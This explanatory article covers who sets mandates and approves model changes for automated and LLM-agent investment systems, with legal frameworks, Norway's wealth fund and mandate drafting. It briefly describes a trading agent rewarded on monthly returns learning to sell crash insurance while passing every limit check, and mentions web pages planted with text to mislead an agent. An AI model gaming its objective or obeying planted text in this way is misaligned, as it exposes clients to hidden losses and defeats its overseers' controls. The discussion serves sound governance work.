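# Who sets the mandate and who approves model changes in automated investment systems

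## Mandates, models and the people who answer for them

An automated investment system is software that allocates money or trades securities without a person choosing each trade. The simplest only return a portfolio to fixed proportions every few months. More elaborate ones forecast returns with statistical models, and some of the newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of the work. In every case, people answer for the result. Since nobody may be watching when a trade happens, they make most of their decisions beforehand, about what the system may do with the money and how it will choose among the permitted options. A pension board might make the first decision once a year while engineers at an investment firm revisit the second every week, which is one reason the two can become inconsistent.

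### The basic terms

The asset owner owns the money or holds it in trust, as the board of a teachers' pension fund does. The manager is the firm that invests the money under authority delegated by the asset owner, such as a fund company that the board hires. The mandate is the approved statement of which instruments and actions are permitted to the manager and its systems, and the limits they must stay within. A very short mandate might allow only listed shares and government bonds, forbid borrowing, and cap holdings in any one company at 5%. Institutions often write their mandate as an investment policy statement (IPS), which also records the fund's objectives. Some of the mandate's bounds are hard limits, and the system must block any order that would breach them. Others are soft targets, which the manager may miss if it reports and explains the miss.

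A model is all the code, parameters, data, prompts and trained components that turn information into portfolio weights or orders. A spreadsheet that ranks companies by price relative to earnings and selects the cheapest fifty to buy is a model. So is an agent, a system built on a language model that plans several steps and uses tools, and may use them to send orders. The definition is deliberately wide, so that rewriting one sentence of an agent's prompt counts as a model change, just as editing the code does.

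Tracking error measures how far a portfolio's returns stray from those of its benchmark, the index or fixed mix of assets against which the asset owner judges it. It is the standard deviation of the difference between the two returns. A fund with a tracking error of 2% a year will finish within two percentage points of its benchmark in about two years out of three, if the differences average zero and follow a bell curve.

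A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can stop an order before it reaches the market, such as a rule that rejects any order above $20 million.

### One order, from the mandate to the market

*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a chain of 44 agents that recommends a long-term allocation for an institution, in enough detail for a reader to trace an order most of the way through. All three authors co-founded Altbridge, a New York firm, so they have an interest in the design, but they present their March 2026 run as a worked example and say it is not evidence of performance.

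The order begins with an investment policy statement (IPS) written by people. It permits 18 liquid asset classes, each held through exchange-traded funds, and caps tracking error at 6% against a benchmark of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The list of asset classes and the 6% cap are hard limits. The soft targets are a return of 3–4% above inflation, volatility of 8–12% and a maximum fall of 25% from peak to trough.

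The next step was the forecast, in which one agent classified the economy as late in its cycle, with a risk of stagflation, and a separate agent for each asset class then estimated that class's return. For shares in developed markets outside the United States, the candidate methods listed in the paper gave estimates from 5.7% to 9.3% a year, and the agent, not a person, settled on 6.7%. People had picked the methods and required the final estimate to lie inside the range of the candidates.

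In portfolio construction, 21 agents each used their own method to turn the forecasts into a complete portfolio. People had chosen 19 of the methods from the standard literature. An agent found the twentieth by searching for a method missing from that list, and the last agent's instructions were to differ as much as possible from the others. A "CIO agent", which imitates a chief investment officer, then blended the results using one of seven combination rules that people had supplied. Developed markets outside the United States were the largest holding, at 15.9% of the fund.

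The blended portfolio had an expected tracking error of 2.41%, well inside the cap. Its expected volatility of 7.54% fell just below the 8–12% band. The band is a soft target, so the design calls for a memo reporting the deviation to the investment committee. The committee can refuse the recommendation, so in this case people decide at the time.

The paper's pipeline stops at the recommendation, so the figures for the remaining steps are invented. Suppose that the fund has $1 billion and already holds 14.9% of it in the relevant exchange-traded fund. The order is the target weight minus the current weight, which is one percentage point, or $10 million. It goes through pre-trade controls before it is sent. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, a critical review of the research by Zhu and Cai (2026), lists the kinds of control that a system with power to send orders needs: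 allow-lists of instruments and venues, ceilings on order size and borrowing, price collars that reject an order too far from the market price, a check for stale data, and human approval above a threshold. This order passes if the ceiling on order size is $20 million, a limit that somebody chose, probably months earlier.

The broker may then fill only part of the order, or fill it at a worse price. The next order starts from the actual holdings, even if they differ from the model's targets.

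CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post for investment professionals, concludes that with agentic systems the real decision is now the design of the system rather than the trade. That is true, but it was already true of any fund that follows a written formula. The harder question is how well the people who approve a design can predict what it will do, which varies widely between types of system.

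### Fixed rules, retrained models and agents

A fixed rule is the easiest to foresee. "Sell shares and buy bonds whenever shares exceed 65% of the fund" gives one answer for every state of the portfolio, and a trustee can work it out by hand. Many portfolio optimisers also belong in this category because a second run on the same data with the same settings should give the same weights, even though doing the arithmetic by hand would be impractical.

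A statistical model learns its parameters from data, and its owners retrain it as new data arrive. Between retrainings it behaves like a fixed rule, even if its formula is too large for anyone to read. Retraining can change the whole mapping from inputs to outputs without anyone editing the code, so a company that ranked tenth on Monday may rank fortieth on Tuesday with its accounts unchanged. Training can also involve chance. Zhu and Cai ask for repeated training runs when a system uses reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, because two runs on the same history may produce different trading policies.

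An agent is probabilistic, so two runs a minute apart can differ. It may also search the web for its own inputs, which makes it hard to define "the same input". Its behavior is therefore best described as a distribution, in which perhaps ninety out of a hundred runs buy and ten hold.

Most real designs combine ordinary code with a language model. Ang and colleagues keep all numerical work, including the optimisers, in code that anyone can rerun exactly, and use the language model for judgements such as which forecasting method to trust this quarter. This confines variation between runs to fewer steps, but those steps are influential because the optimisers use the judged forecasts as inputs.

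### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often does not.

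Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition matters. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. Engineers have commonly blamed variation in language models' results on the parallel processors in graphics chips, which may finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post published by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines in September 2025, Horace He argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. The operations that a language model uses to generate text do not depend on which processor finishes first, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same results.

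A server processes many users' prompts together in batches whose size depends on traffic. For speed, the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a user's answer depends very slightly on how many other people sent a prompt at the same moment. Usually the difference disappears, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and all the later text builds on that token.

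He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After he replaced the calculations with versions whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

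*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports that the number and version of the graphics chips, as well as batch size, can change a model's answers. The effect is worst in models that reason at length before answering, as investment agents tend to do, because a rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows.

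A manager that runs a model on its own machines can therefore have exact repeatability if it accepts slower answers and freezes the hardware and software. A manager that rents the model over the internet controls neither the traffic nor the provider's updates. Full repeatability would be useful because an auditor could reconstruct a past decision, but a committee would still not know how the agent will respond to future news.

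### What the system may do, and how it decides

The mandate sets what the system may do, while the model determines how it decides. In the design by Ang and colleagues, the model can change without changing the mandate. After each rebalancing, a "meta agent" compares past forecasts with realised returns over a rolling three-year window, looks for systematic errors, and rewrites the other agents' prompts and code. It may not alter the investment policy statement (IPS) or the files that deal with compliance with it. A person must approve any rewrite above a materiality threshold. A change is material if it may alter behaviour, risk or compliance enough to need new testing and approval.

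One rewrite they suggest would instruct the forecasting agents to mark down expensive shares more heavily. In the March 2026 run, the agent for US growth shares had already cut its forecast from a blended 8.2% to 6.2%, largely because of price. A stronger instruction would cut it further and would probably move money out of US growth shares. The list of 18 asset classes, the 6% cap and the wording of the IPS would all stay the same.

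There is a lot of room for such changes. The recommended portfolio held 44.9% in shares against the benchmark's 60%, which most trustees would consider a big departure, yet it used less than half of its tracking-error allowance.

There is a less obvious problem, which is that a model also does the measuring. Expected tracking error comes from a formula,

TE = √[(w − b)ᵀ Σ (w − b)],

where w is the list of portfolio weights, b the list of benchmark weights, and Σ a table of estimates of how volatile each asset is and how closely the assets move together. In the system that Ang and colleagues describe, an agent estimates Σ. Suppose that a portfolio stands at 5.8% and a new estimation method puts the same holdings at 6.3%. The fund has breached a hard limit without trading. If the new method instead gives 5%, the system may now take more risk than the board had in mind when it wrote "6%". So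 a change to the model can leave the mandate intact on paper and loosen it in practice.

### What is in use in 2026

Public discussion often conflates systems that research or recommend investments with systems that trade. Zhu and Cai distinguish the tools an agent can reach, the authority delegated to it, and its skill at investing. A research agent with read-only access can leak a secret or embarrass the firm. If the same agent can send orders, it can also lose money within seconds, even though its forecasts are no better or worse.

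Man Numeric, the quantitative equity unit of the hedge fund firm Man Group, built AlphaGPT to imitate its own researchers. The system searches data for ideas, writes the code for a strategy and tests it on historical prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, an interview with a portfolio manager at the unit, says the output then enters the same research and committee process as human work. In July 2026, Gary Collier, Man Group's chief technology officer, said on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that AI agents had devised 15 or 20 models that a human investment committee then cleared to trade client assets, according to The Transcript Desk's *One of the World’s Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. An earlier report, Hedgeweek's *Man group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery*,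 gave a figure of several dozen approved signals. The two figures may not conflict, since one model can combine many signals.

Hedgeweek also describes those signals as rule-based. If that is accurate, the unpredictable part of the process ends before any money moves, because the agent only proposes signals and what goes live is code that the committee can freeze and test. Such code is much easier to approve than an agent that trades.

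Aladdin, the investment platform of the asset manager BlackRock, is harder to classify because it does so much. The CFA Institute post cites it alongside AlphaGPT as a sign that the architecture for autonomous action has arrived. BlackRock describes it more modestly, as a platform for analytics, portfolio construction and risk management that helps managers make better-informed decisions. BlackRock therefore claims that Aladdin supports the people who invest, not that it trades autonomously.

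The clearest public case of agents that do trade is in retail investing. In late May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its app. The Information reported that these agents can carry out a strategy with a set sum in a dedicated account without a human approving each transaction. According to Zhu and Cai, Robinhood told the US securities regulator in July that customers had opened nearly 100,000 such accounts, holding a little over $100 million. That is roughly $1,000 an account, and they caution that the company's figures do not show how many of the accounts are active or profitable. At Man Group, which manages more than $225 billion according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), the committee must still give its approval before an agent's work can affect clients' money.

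## Who sets the mandate

A Robinhood customer who gives an agent $1,000 to trade with is asset owner, governing board and risk manager at once. For most invested money, these roles are divided among more people. A teacher's pension contributions, for example, go into a trust governed by a board of trustees. The board hires a manager, and the manager employs the people who run the software. Each of them can delegate only the authority they received from the level above.

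### From the asset owner to the trading desk

The governing board acts for the asset owner. It decides what the money is for and how much of it the fund can afford to lose along the way, then turns those judgements into an objective, a benchmark, a list of permitted instruments and the main risk limits. It also chooses the manager. If the trust deed or a statute reserves a decision to someone else, such as a sponsoring employer or a parliament, the board has to refer it to them.

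The manager's board decides whether the firm will accept the mandate and whether it has the staff and systems to carry it out. The board may set tighter limits than the client's, for example by banning an instrument that the firm cannot value reliably. It cannot loosen the client's limits itself, so if it thinks one is a mistake, it has to ask the client to change it.

Below that board, the chief investment officer (CIO) or an investment committee decides, within the mandate, which strategies to run, which models to run them with, and how much of the tracking-error allowance each may use. In CFA Institute's post, the committee also decides where autonomy is acceptable for agents and what evidence the firm needs before expanding it. Anything that would need a new instrument or a looser limit goes back to the board.

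The risk function measures positions against the limits, blocks orders that would breach them and reports breaches, but does not choose investments. A request for a waiver must go to whoever set the limit. When carrying out an order, the trading desk chooses only the timing, the broker and the size of each trade. In an automated system, much of the desk is software, with a few people watching it.

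Suppose a system calculates that holding stock-index futures instead of shares would save money, but futures are not on the client's list of permitted investments. The system must keep buying shares until the trustees add futures to the list, which they cannot do if the trust deed bars derivatives. The desk is the first to see the saving but cannot approve futures. The CIO can judge whether the saving justifies a request. The risk function must establish that it can value and monitor the contracts, and the manager's board must agree that the firm will support them.

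A board can also unintentionally change how much freedom the software has. Ang and colleagues point out that tightening the tracking-error bound, or adding minimum holdings for particular asset classes, moves their system towards close supervision, while relaxing the bound moves it towards autonomy. Trustees who raise the bound from 2% to 6% give the agents a much wider choice of portfolios, even though they may think they are only discussing market risk.

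### The legal basis in four settings

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension plans in the United States. Section 402 requires every plan to have a written document naming at least one fiduciary, a person legally bound to act for the members, with authority to control and manage the plan. If the document allows it, the named fiduciary may appoint an investment manager. Section 3(38) restricts that role to registered investment advisers, banks and insurance companies that acknowledge in writing that they are fiduciaries. Software cannot fill the role, so the firm that runs a software agent holds the appointment and is responsible for what the agent does. Section 405(d) largely relieves the trustees of liability for the manager's individual decisions, but whoever made the appointment must still choose the manager prudently and monitor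 its work.

Section 404 requires fiduciaries to follow the plan's governing documents where these are consistent with the Act. In guidance first issued in 1994, the Department of Labor counted an IPS among those documents if the named fiduciary had issued it. But the Act does not require an IPS, only a procedure for setting a funding policy, which is less specific. Ang and colleagues therefore overstate the law when they say institutional investors are already legally required to have an IPS. Many plans have one because it is good practice and helps in court.

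Section 35 of the Pensions Act 1995 makes the trustees of a UK pension scheme responsible for a written statement of investment principles. Regulations made in 2005 require the statement to cover matters including the kinds of investment the scheme will hold, the balance between them, and how the trustees will measure and manage risk. Schemes with fewer than 100 members are generally exempt. The trustees must take written advice and consult the employer, but the scheme's rules cannot make an investment depend on the employer's consent.

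Section 34 lets the trustees delegate investment decisions to a fund manager. Under section 36, the manager must try to give effect to the principles in the statement "so far as reasonably practicable". That phrase is too imprecise to program as a pre-trade control. The exact figures are usually in the contract between the trustees and the manager, and their authority comes from the statement.

Investors in a mutual fund accept its mandate by buying shares, without negotiating the terms. Under section 8(b) of the US Investment Company Act of 1940, the fund's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, must state its policies on matters such as borrowing, lending and concentration in a single industry. Section 13 prevents the fund from departing from those policies without a shareholder vote. The fund's directors oversee the adviser, but neither they nor the adviser can waive such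 a policy. An automated strategy that gradually concentrates the fund in technology shares may therefore break a legal commitment even if every committee at the firm approves of the positions.

In the European Union, Commission Directive 2010/43/EU, which covers the EU's standard retail funds, makes the fund manager's senior management responsible for implementing the investment policy set out in the prospectus or fund rules. It also requires a permanent risk function that is independent of the units managing the money, with some allowance for small firms.

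A private client of an automated adviser, or robo-adviser, in effect sets the mandate by answering questions about age, income, goals and tolerance for losses. The robo-adviser uses the answers to assign a portfolio. US advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In February 2017 guidance, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked robo-advisers to consider whether their questions gather enough information and whether the process catches inconsistent answers. Firms that run many similar accounts often also rely on the SEC's Rule 3a-4, which requires them to let each client impose reasonable restrictions, such as excluding a particular company. In the EU, under Article 54 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, the firm remains responsible for judging suitability, however much of the process it automates.

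Clients answer the questionnaire, but the firm writes the rule that turns their answers into a portfolio. For example, a firm might score each client out of 100 and put anyone above 60 in a portfolio with 70% in shares, and everyone else in one with 50%. A client who scores 62 gets the 70% portfolio. If the product team later raises the threshold to 65, she belongs in the 50% portfolio, even though her answers and circumstances have not changed. The scoring rule is therefore part of her mandate, and someone other than the product team should own it.

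### Norway's Government Pension Fund Global

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil wealth, is worth $2.3 trillion, according to MyJoyOnline's October 2026 news report *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. The chain of authority that sets its mandate was built for human managers, but it is still a good case to study because the rules at several levels are public and mostly numerical.

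Norway's parliament, the Storting, is at the top and endorses the decisions that matter most for risk and return, while operational decisions should be made close to the markets, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025). The ministry issues the main mandate to Norges Bank, the central bank. Finansdepartementet's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), as amended on 7 November 2025, sets a strategic benchmark of 70% equities and 30% bonds and allows the actual equity share to vary between 60% and 80%. Unlisted property may reach 7% of the fund and unlisted renewable-energy infrastructure 2%. The bank must aim to keep expected tracking error at or below 1.25 percentage points. Within these limits, it makes investment decisions independently of the ministry.

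The ministry also directs the central bank's Executive Board to set further limits on risks that, in its experience, expected tracking error captures poorly, including credit, liquidity and counterparty risk. The Board must normally show these limits to the ministry at least three weeks before adopting them. The Board must also approve every financial instrument and market before the fund invests in it, and every country whose government bonds the fund buys.

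Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) is the arm of Norges Bank that runs the fund. Its *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, which the Board addresses to NBIM's chief executive, sets out the Board's limits. If this mandate conflicts with the ministry's, the ministry's prevails. At least 60% of the equity portfolio must overlap with the benchmark, and borrowing in the listed portfolio may not exceed 5% of its value. The chief executive must also aim to keep expected shortfall, measured here as the fund's average lag behind its benchmark across the worst 2.5% of outcomes, within 3.75% a year.

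The limits on share ownership show how the ministry, the Board and the chief executive divide authority. The ministry bars the fund from owning more than 10% of the voting shares in any company, but it exempts property companies and tells the Board to set a separate ceiling for the listed ones. The Board chose 30%. The chief executive can therefore decide on her own that the fund will hold 25% of a listed property company, but she would need the Board's approval for 35%. The Board would itself need the ministry's approval for the fund to own 12% of a carmaker.

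The chief executive may delegate investment decisions further, but each internal or external portfolio must have its own formal mandate that sets at least an investment universe and risk limits. No single external manager may run more than 0.5% of the fund. Some deals must go to the Board, including investments above $2.5 billion in unlisted property or renewable infrastructure and stakes above $500 million in companies preparing to list. The chief executive must notify the Board of any breach. If extreme volatility threatens the expected-shortfall limit, she must promptly recommend measures to the Board, which decides on them.

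Norway also gives control of the measurements to someone other than the people being measured. The bank proposes a method for calculating expected tracking error and Finansdepartementet has to approve it, so the bank cannot create room under the 1.25-point limit by adopting a formula that gives a lower figure. The Board approves the method for expected shortfall. According to Norges Bank Investment Management, the Board's published risk principles specify three years of equally weighted weekly prices for tracking error and weekly prices from January 2007 onwards for expected shortfall. A crash therefore drops out of the tracking-error estimate after three years, whereas the 2008 crisis stays in the expected-shortfall estimate for as long as the Board keeps that starting date.

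In its 2026 white paper, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the capital paid in and the return on the benchmark that the ministry sets, and it calls the choice of equity share the most important decision. The percentage somewhat overstates the politicians' contribution, since money paid in is not an investment result. Even so, it suggests that a very good model would not have rescued the fund from a badly chosen mandate.

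Delegated authority can also be taken back. Until late 2025, a Council on Ethics recommended that the fund sell its shares in certain companies, and the Executive Board made the final decision. MyJoyOnline reports that parliament then paused such sales, a few weeks after the Trump administration objected to the sale of the fund's Caterpillar shares. The current mandate keeps out companies already excluded under the guidelines as they stood on 6 November 2025. HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* reports that in October 2026 a government-appointed commission recommended letting the fund buy shares in large Western defence companies again, a change that only parliament can adopt. If an automated system uses an exclusion list, a named person needs to know which body currently has the right to change that list.

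Folketrygdfondet's *Investeringsmandat Statens pensjonsfond Norge (SPN)* (2025), the mandate for Norway's smaller domestic fund, shows the ministry's wording in italics on a grey background and the board's additions in ordinary type. Anyone who wants to change a rule can therefore see whether to ask the ministry or the board.

### Who should decide what

The table shows one way to assign decisions when a pension fund hires an outside manager. Several people may advise on each decision, but one person or body is accountable for it.

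| Decision | Accountable | What those below may decide | What they must refer up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments the system may hold | Asset owner's governing board | The CIO may use fewer than the list allows | Any instrument missing from the list |
| Risk limits | Asset owner's governing board | The manager's board may set tighter ones; the CIO shares the allowance among strategies | Any looser limit, or a new way of measuring an existing one |
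| Actions the system may take, such as sending orders without human approval | Manager's board, within what the client permits | The CIO may withhold an action from a particular system | Any action new to the firm's systems |
| The system's objective, meaning what the software tries to maximise | CIO | Builders may propose and test versions | Any version that departs from the fund's own objective |
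| Power to stop the system | Head of the risk function | The desk may stop it at once and report | Any attempt to overrule a stop, which goes to the manager's board |

In Norway, the ministry defines the broad universe of instruments, and the Executive Board approves each instrument within it. This division works because the ministry's text prevails in a conflict. When two bodies share a decision without such a rule, each can assume that the other has checked.

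Firms are probably most likely to leave the system's objective without an owner, because it looks like a technical setting. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that the objective should go through the same review, approval and version control as any other risk policy, because a system can pursue the wrong goal while staying within its limits. An agent that may trade options and is rewarded for each month's return could learn to sell insurance against market crashes. This would earn a small premium nearly every month but lose a very large amount in the month of a crash. Depending on how the firm measures risk, every order might pass the limit checks.

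The CIO is accountable for the objective because someone has to translate the fund's purpose into a formula, and trustees cannot be expected to do that. The risk function should still review the formula, since a CIO whose bonus depends on this year's return has an incentive to prefer one that rewards selling options.

### Why the builders should not own the limits

The people who build a model know the most about it, but their incentives are a reason not to let them set its limits. Researchers and portfolio managers usually share in the gains from a good year but do not pay back the losses from a bad one, so a looser limit is worth more to them than to the client. CFA Institute's post describes a related case at the hedge fund firm Two Sigma, which paid $90 million in January 2025 to settle SEC charges after a researcher had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate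 oversight. That case concerned models rather than mandates, but it shows how long a change can go unchallenged when the person making it is also the expert on it.

Even an honest builder would be a poor choice to set the limit, because the model and the limit would then rest on the same assumptions. Suppose a system takes two positions, each of which adds 1% of tracking error on its own, under a limit of 1.5%. A builder who believes the two are uncorrelated will calculate a total of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4%, and the portfolio will pass. If the correlation is really 0.8, the total is √(1² + 1² + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.9%, which is well over the limit. A builder who is wrong about the correlation will choose the wrong positions and then certify them with the same wrong number. Someone with a separate estimate of the correlation might notice the error.

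Norway applies the principle even to advice. The Ministry of Finance's mandate requires the central bank staff who prepare the Board's recommendations on strategy or mandate changes to be independent of the people and investment units whose results those recommendations could affect.

The counter-argument is that boards are not equipped to set these limits well. Many trustees are there to represent members or the employer, and few could say whether a tracking-error cap should be 1.25% or 3%. A rigid cap set in a calm year may force sales near the bottom of a crash, because expected tracking error rises in turbulent markets even if the fund does not trade. A cap set far too high does not constrain the fund at all. And a board that cannot follow the discussion will tend to approve whatever the builders recommend, so the builders effectively set the limits.

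I think this objection is serious, but it is a reason to help boards rather than bypass them. A board has to decide how far the fund can be allowed to fall behind its benchmark, which doesn't require estimating correlations. If someone translates the limits into money, a former teacher on a pension board can have a sensible opinion about them. On a fund of $2.3 trillion, Norway's 1.25-point limit on tracking error comes to about $29 billion. If the fund used all of it, it could expect to miss the benchmark by more than that, in either direction, in roughly one year out of three. The limit on expected shortfall, which is the average lag in the worst 2.5% of cases, comes to about $86 billion.

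The other usual remedies are training, a technically qualified board member, and advice from someone with no stake in the decision. UK trustees have to take written advice, as noted above. Norway's Executive Board must assess its own work and competence every year and send the assessment to the ministry, which makes it a little harder for the board to rate itself generously. The ministry also pays outsiders to examine how the fund is run. Andrew Ang co-wrote one such review in 2014, twelve years before he published the design with 44 agents. None of these remedies is foolproof, since consultants may favour products that their own firms sell and the rest of a board can end up deferring to its only expert. The system's builders should attend to explain how a proposed limit would affect it, but they should not vote.

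### How common such governance is

Hardly anyone has measured this. Aldridge and Krawciw report two figures that both suggest a gap between the use of AI and the rules for it.

In an informal LinkedIn poll of finance professionals in May 2026, 88% reported no operational governance framework for agentic AI, and none reported being unaware of such AI in their institution or industry. The paper gives no sample size, and the respondents chose themselves. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that people who answer such polls probably pay more attention to AI than most, so the true share without a framework is likely to be higher. It could just as easily be lower, if people frustrated by the lack of a framework were more likely to respond.

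The phrase "institution or industry" is a bigger problem. Someone who has read about trading agents at other firms, but whose own firm has none, is aware of agentic AI in the industry and would reasonably report having no framework for it. The reported answers therefore do not establish that nearly all respondents know of agentic AI in production at their own firm, although Aldridge and Krawciw treat the poll as confirming this in their introduction.

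The other figure comes from public records, which makes it the better evidence of the two because other researchers can check it. Aldridge and Krawciw examined Form ADV, the disclosure form that investment advisers file with the SEC, for 100 of the largest US money managers. They found that 75 disclosed some use of AI and that 24 of those, or 32%, also disclosed a formal governance policy. But the form is meant to describe a firm's business, fees and conflicts of interest, so a manager may have a thorough internal policy that it doesn't mention there. A policy that is disclosed may also not be followed. "Some use of AI" can mean anything from a chatbot that summarises meetings to a model that picks shares, and the count includes only large firms.

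The two figures also don't show who sets the limits. One of the 24 managers with a formal policy could still let its research team set the risk limits for the team's own models.

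## Writing a mandate that software can be held to

Mandate wording that works for a human manager may be useless to a program. A manager told to "avoid undue concentration" can ask the trustees what they meant, but a pre-trade control needs a number, a formula and a source of data before it can reject an order. The drafters have to supply these for the instruments the system may hold, the limits on its positions and the actions it may take. They should also write down the system's objective, which is easy to leave to the people who build it.

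### Instruments

A board can list the investments it permits and forbid all others, which is called a closed list, or it can list only the investments it forbids. The choice matters when a new product comes to market. Trustees who excluded "cryptocurrencies" in 2019 ruled out bitcoin, but perhaps not the exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin that US regulators approved in 2024. A closed list from 2019 would have kept out both. The drawback of a closed list is delay, since the system must ignore a useful new bond fund until somebody adds it. That delay is usually worth accepting when software can search a whole market for whatever scores best, because the search may well find something the trustees forgot to exclude.

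A closed list is also simple to code. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, use a single test that fails any recommendation whose ticker is outside the allowed set. But the list has to be exact. The IPS of Ang and colleagues permits "US Large Cap" shares through exchange-traded funds, and some funds that fit this description use derivatives to double the index's daily return. A human manager would guess that the trustees did not want those, but a program would accept them unless the drafters named the permitted funds or barred leveraged ones.

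Look-through means counting what a fund or derivative contains. Suppose a portfolio has 4% in a company's shares and 20% in an index fund that has 7% in the same company. The true exposure is 4% + 20% × 7%, or 5.4%. In the March 2026 run, the recommended portfolio had 8.9% in US large companies and 4.4% in US growth shares, and many big technology companies belong to both groups. According to the instruction file for the large-company agent, ten stocks may make up 30% or more of the index. The 8.9% holding alone could put about 2.7% of the whole portfolio into ten companies, and a check on the 18 asset classes would not reveal this.

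The price paid for a derivative can be a poor guide to its exposure. A call option on 10,000 shares trading at $100 might cost $40,000. If its "delta" is 0.5, meaning the option gains 50 cents when the share gains a dollar, it behaves like 5,000 shares, worth $500,000. The delta changes with the share price, so the system must recalculate it. Funds may also publish their holdings weeks late. The drafters should specify how old the holdings data may be and what happens if there are none, in which case the cautious choice is to bar the fund.

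### Limits

Each limit needs a measurement rule, and each rule leaves something for the drafters to settle.

| Limit | Measurement rule | What the drafters must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Exposure to one issuer ÷ net assets | Whether funds and derivatives count |
| Leverage | (Long positions + short positions) ÷ net assets | Whether hedges may offset each other |
| Liquidity | Shares held ÷ (average daily volume × share of that volume the fund may take) = days to sell | How many days of trading to average |
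| Tracking error | Standard deviation of portfolio return minus benchmark return | The data and method behind the estimate |
| Loss | 1 − (current value ÷ highest earlier value) | Whether the loss is real or simulated, and over what period |

The leverage formula adds short positions, which gain when prices fall, to long ones. A fund with net assets of $100 million that owns $100 million of shares and is short $110 million of others has a net exposure of −$10 million, but its leverage is 2.1. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated market for testing whether trading agents obey rules, applies a similar check to every new short sale. It rejects the order if (L + S + q)p/E exceeds the cap, where L and S are the shares already held long and short, q is the size of the order, p the price and E the account's net assets. The cap is 2 in the setting modelled on the United States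 and 1 in the one modelled on mainland China.

Leverage can also rise without a trade. A fund with $150 million of shares and $50 million of debt has leverage of 1.5. If the shares lose 20%, it has $120 million of shares and $70 million of net assets, so its leverage is 1.7.

For liquidity, suppose a fund owns two million shares of a company whose shares trade a million a day, and its sales may make up no more than a fifth of that volume. It needs ten days to sell. If volume halves in a crisis, it needs twenty, so an estimate based on average volume in a calm year would be too short. SEC Rule 22e-4 sets a cruder test for US mutual funds. They may not buy more illiquid investments once these exceed 15% of net assets, and an investment is illiquid if the fund cannot reasonably expect to sell it within seven days without significantly moving its price.

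A tracking-error limit should come with an approved method of estimation, as Norway's does.

A loss limit is different because no pre-trade control can stop the market from falling, so the drafters have to specify what happens when the limit is reached. For example, the system might have to stop adding risk after a 15% fall while the investment committee decides what to do next. The mandate could instead require the system to sell everything automatically, but that may lock in the loss at the worst moment.

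### Actions

Two systems with the same holdings and limits can differ greatly in the actions they can take. The safest way to specify those actions in the mandate is again as a closed list.

The mandate should first specify which order types the system may use, because they affect what a control can check. A market order accepts whatever price is available, while a limit order sets the worst acceptable price. If the mandate permits only limit orders priced within 1% of the last trade, software can test each one before sending it. The mandate should also name the exchanges and brokers the system may use, since each has different settlement rules and a different risk of failure.

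A ban on borrowing has to cover more than loans. Buying on margin is borrowing, and so is short selling, in which the fund borrows shares to sell them. If the system spends the proceeds of a sale before they arrive, the fund may also be borrowing from its broker, usually for a day. The drafters may choose to allow this, but they should state their choice so that programmers don't have to guess.

The system needs to be able to pay for what it buys, which is a much narrower power than moving cash freely. It can be allowed to settle trades through the fund's custodian but not to send money elsewhere or add a new payee.

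Outside tools need separate permissions for reading and sending information. An agent that searches the web for "effect of selling two million shares of Company X" reveals to the search provider what the fund may be about to do. The pages it reads may also contain text planted to mislead it. The mandate should list any of the system's own files that it may change. The IPS should not be among them, as in the design by Ang and colleagues.

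### Hard limits and soft targets

The table shows how the two kinds of bound work in practice by comparing each bound in that design's IPS with the March 2026 recommendation.

| Bound | Type | March 2026 figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 permitted asset classes | Hard | No holdings outside them | Held |
| Tracking error of at most 6% | Hard | 2.41% | Held |
| Return of 3–4% above inflation | Soft | 6.87% before inflation | Depends on the inflation figure |
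| Volatility of 8–12% | Soft | 7.54% | Missed |
| Fall from peak of at most 25% | Soft | 25.6%, simulated | Missed |

The return target has no rule for which inflation rate to subtract. Inflation was 2.4% at the time, and the agent that forecasts the economy expected it to rise towards 3%. Subtracting 2.4% from the expected return leaves about 4.5%, above the target range, while subtracting 3% leaves 3.9%, within it.

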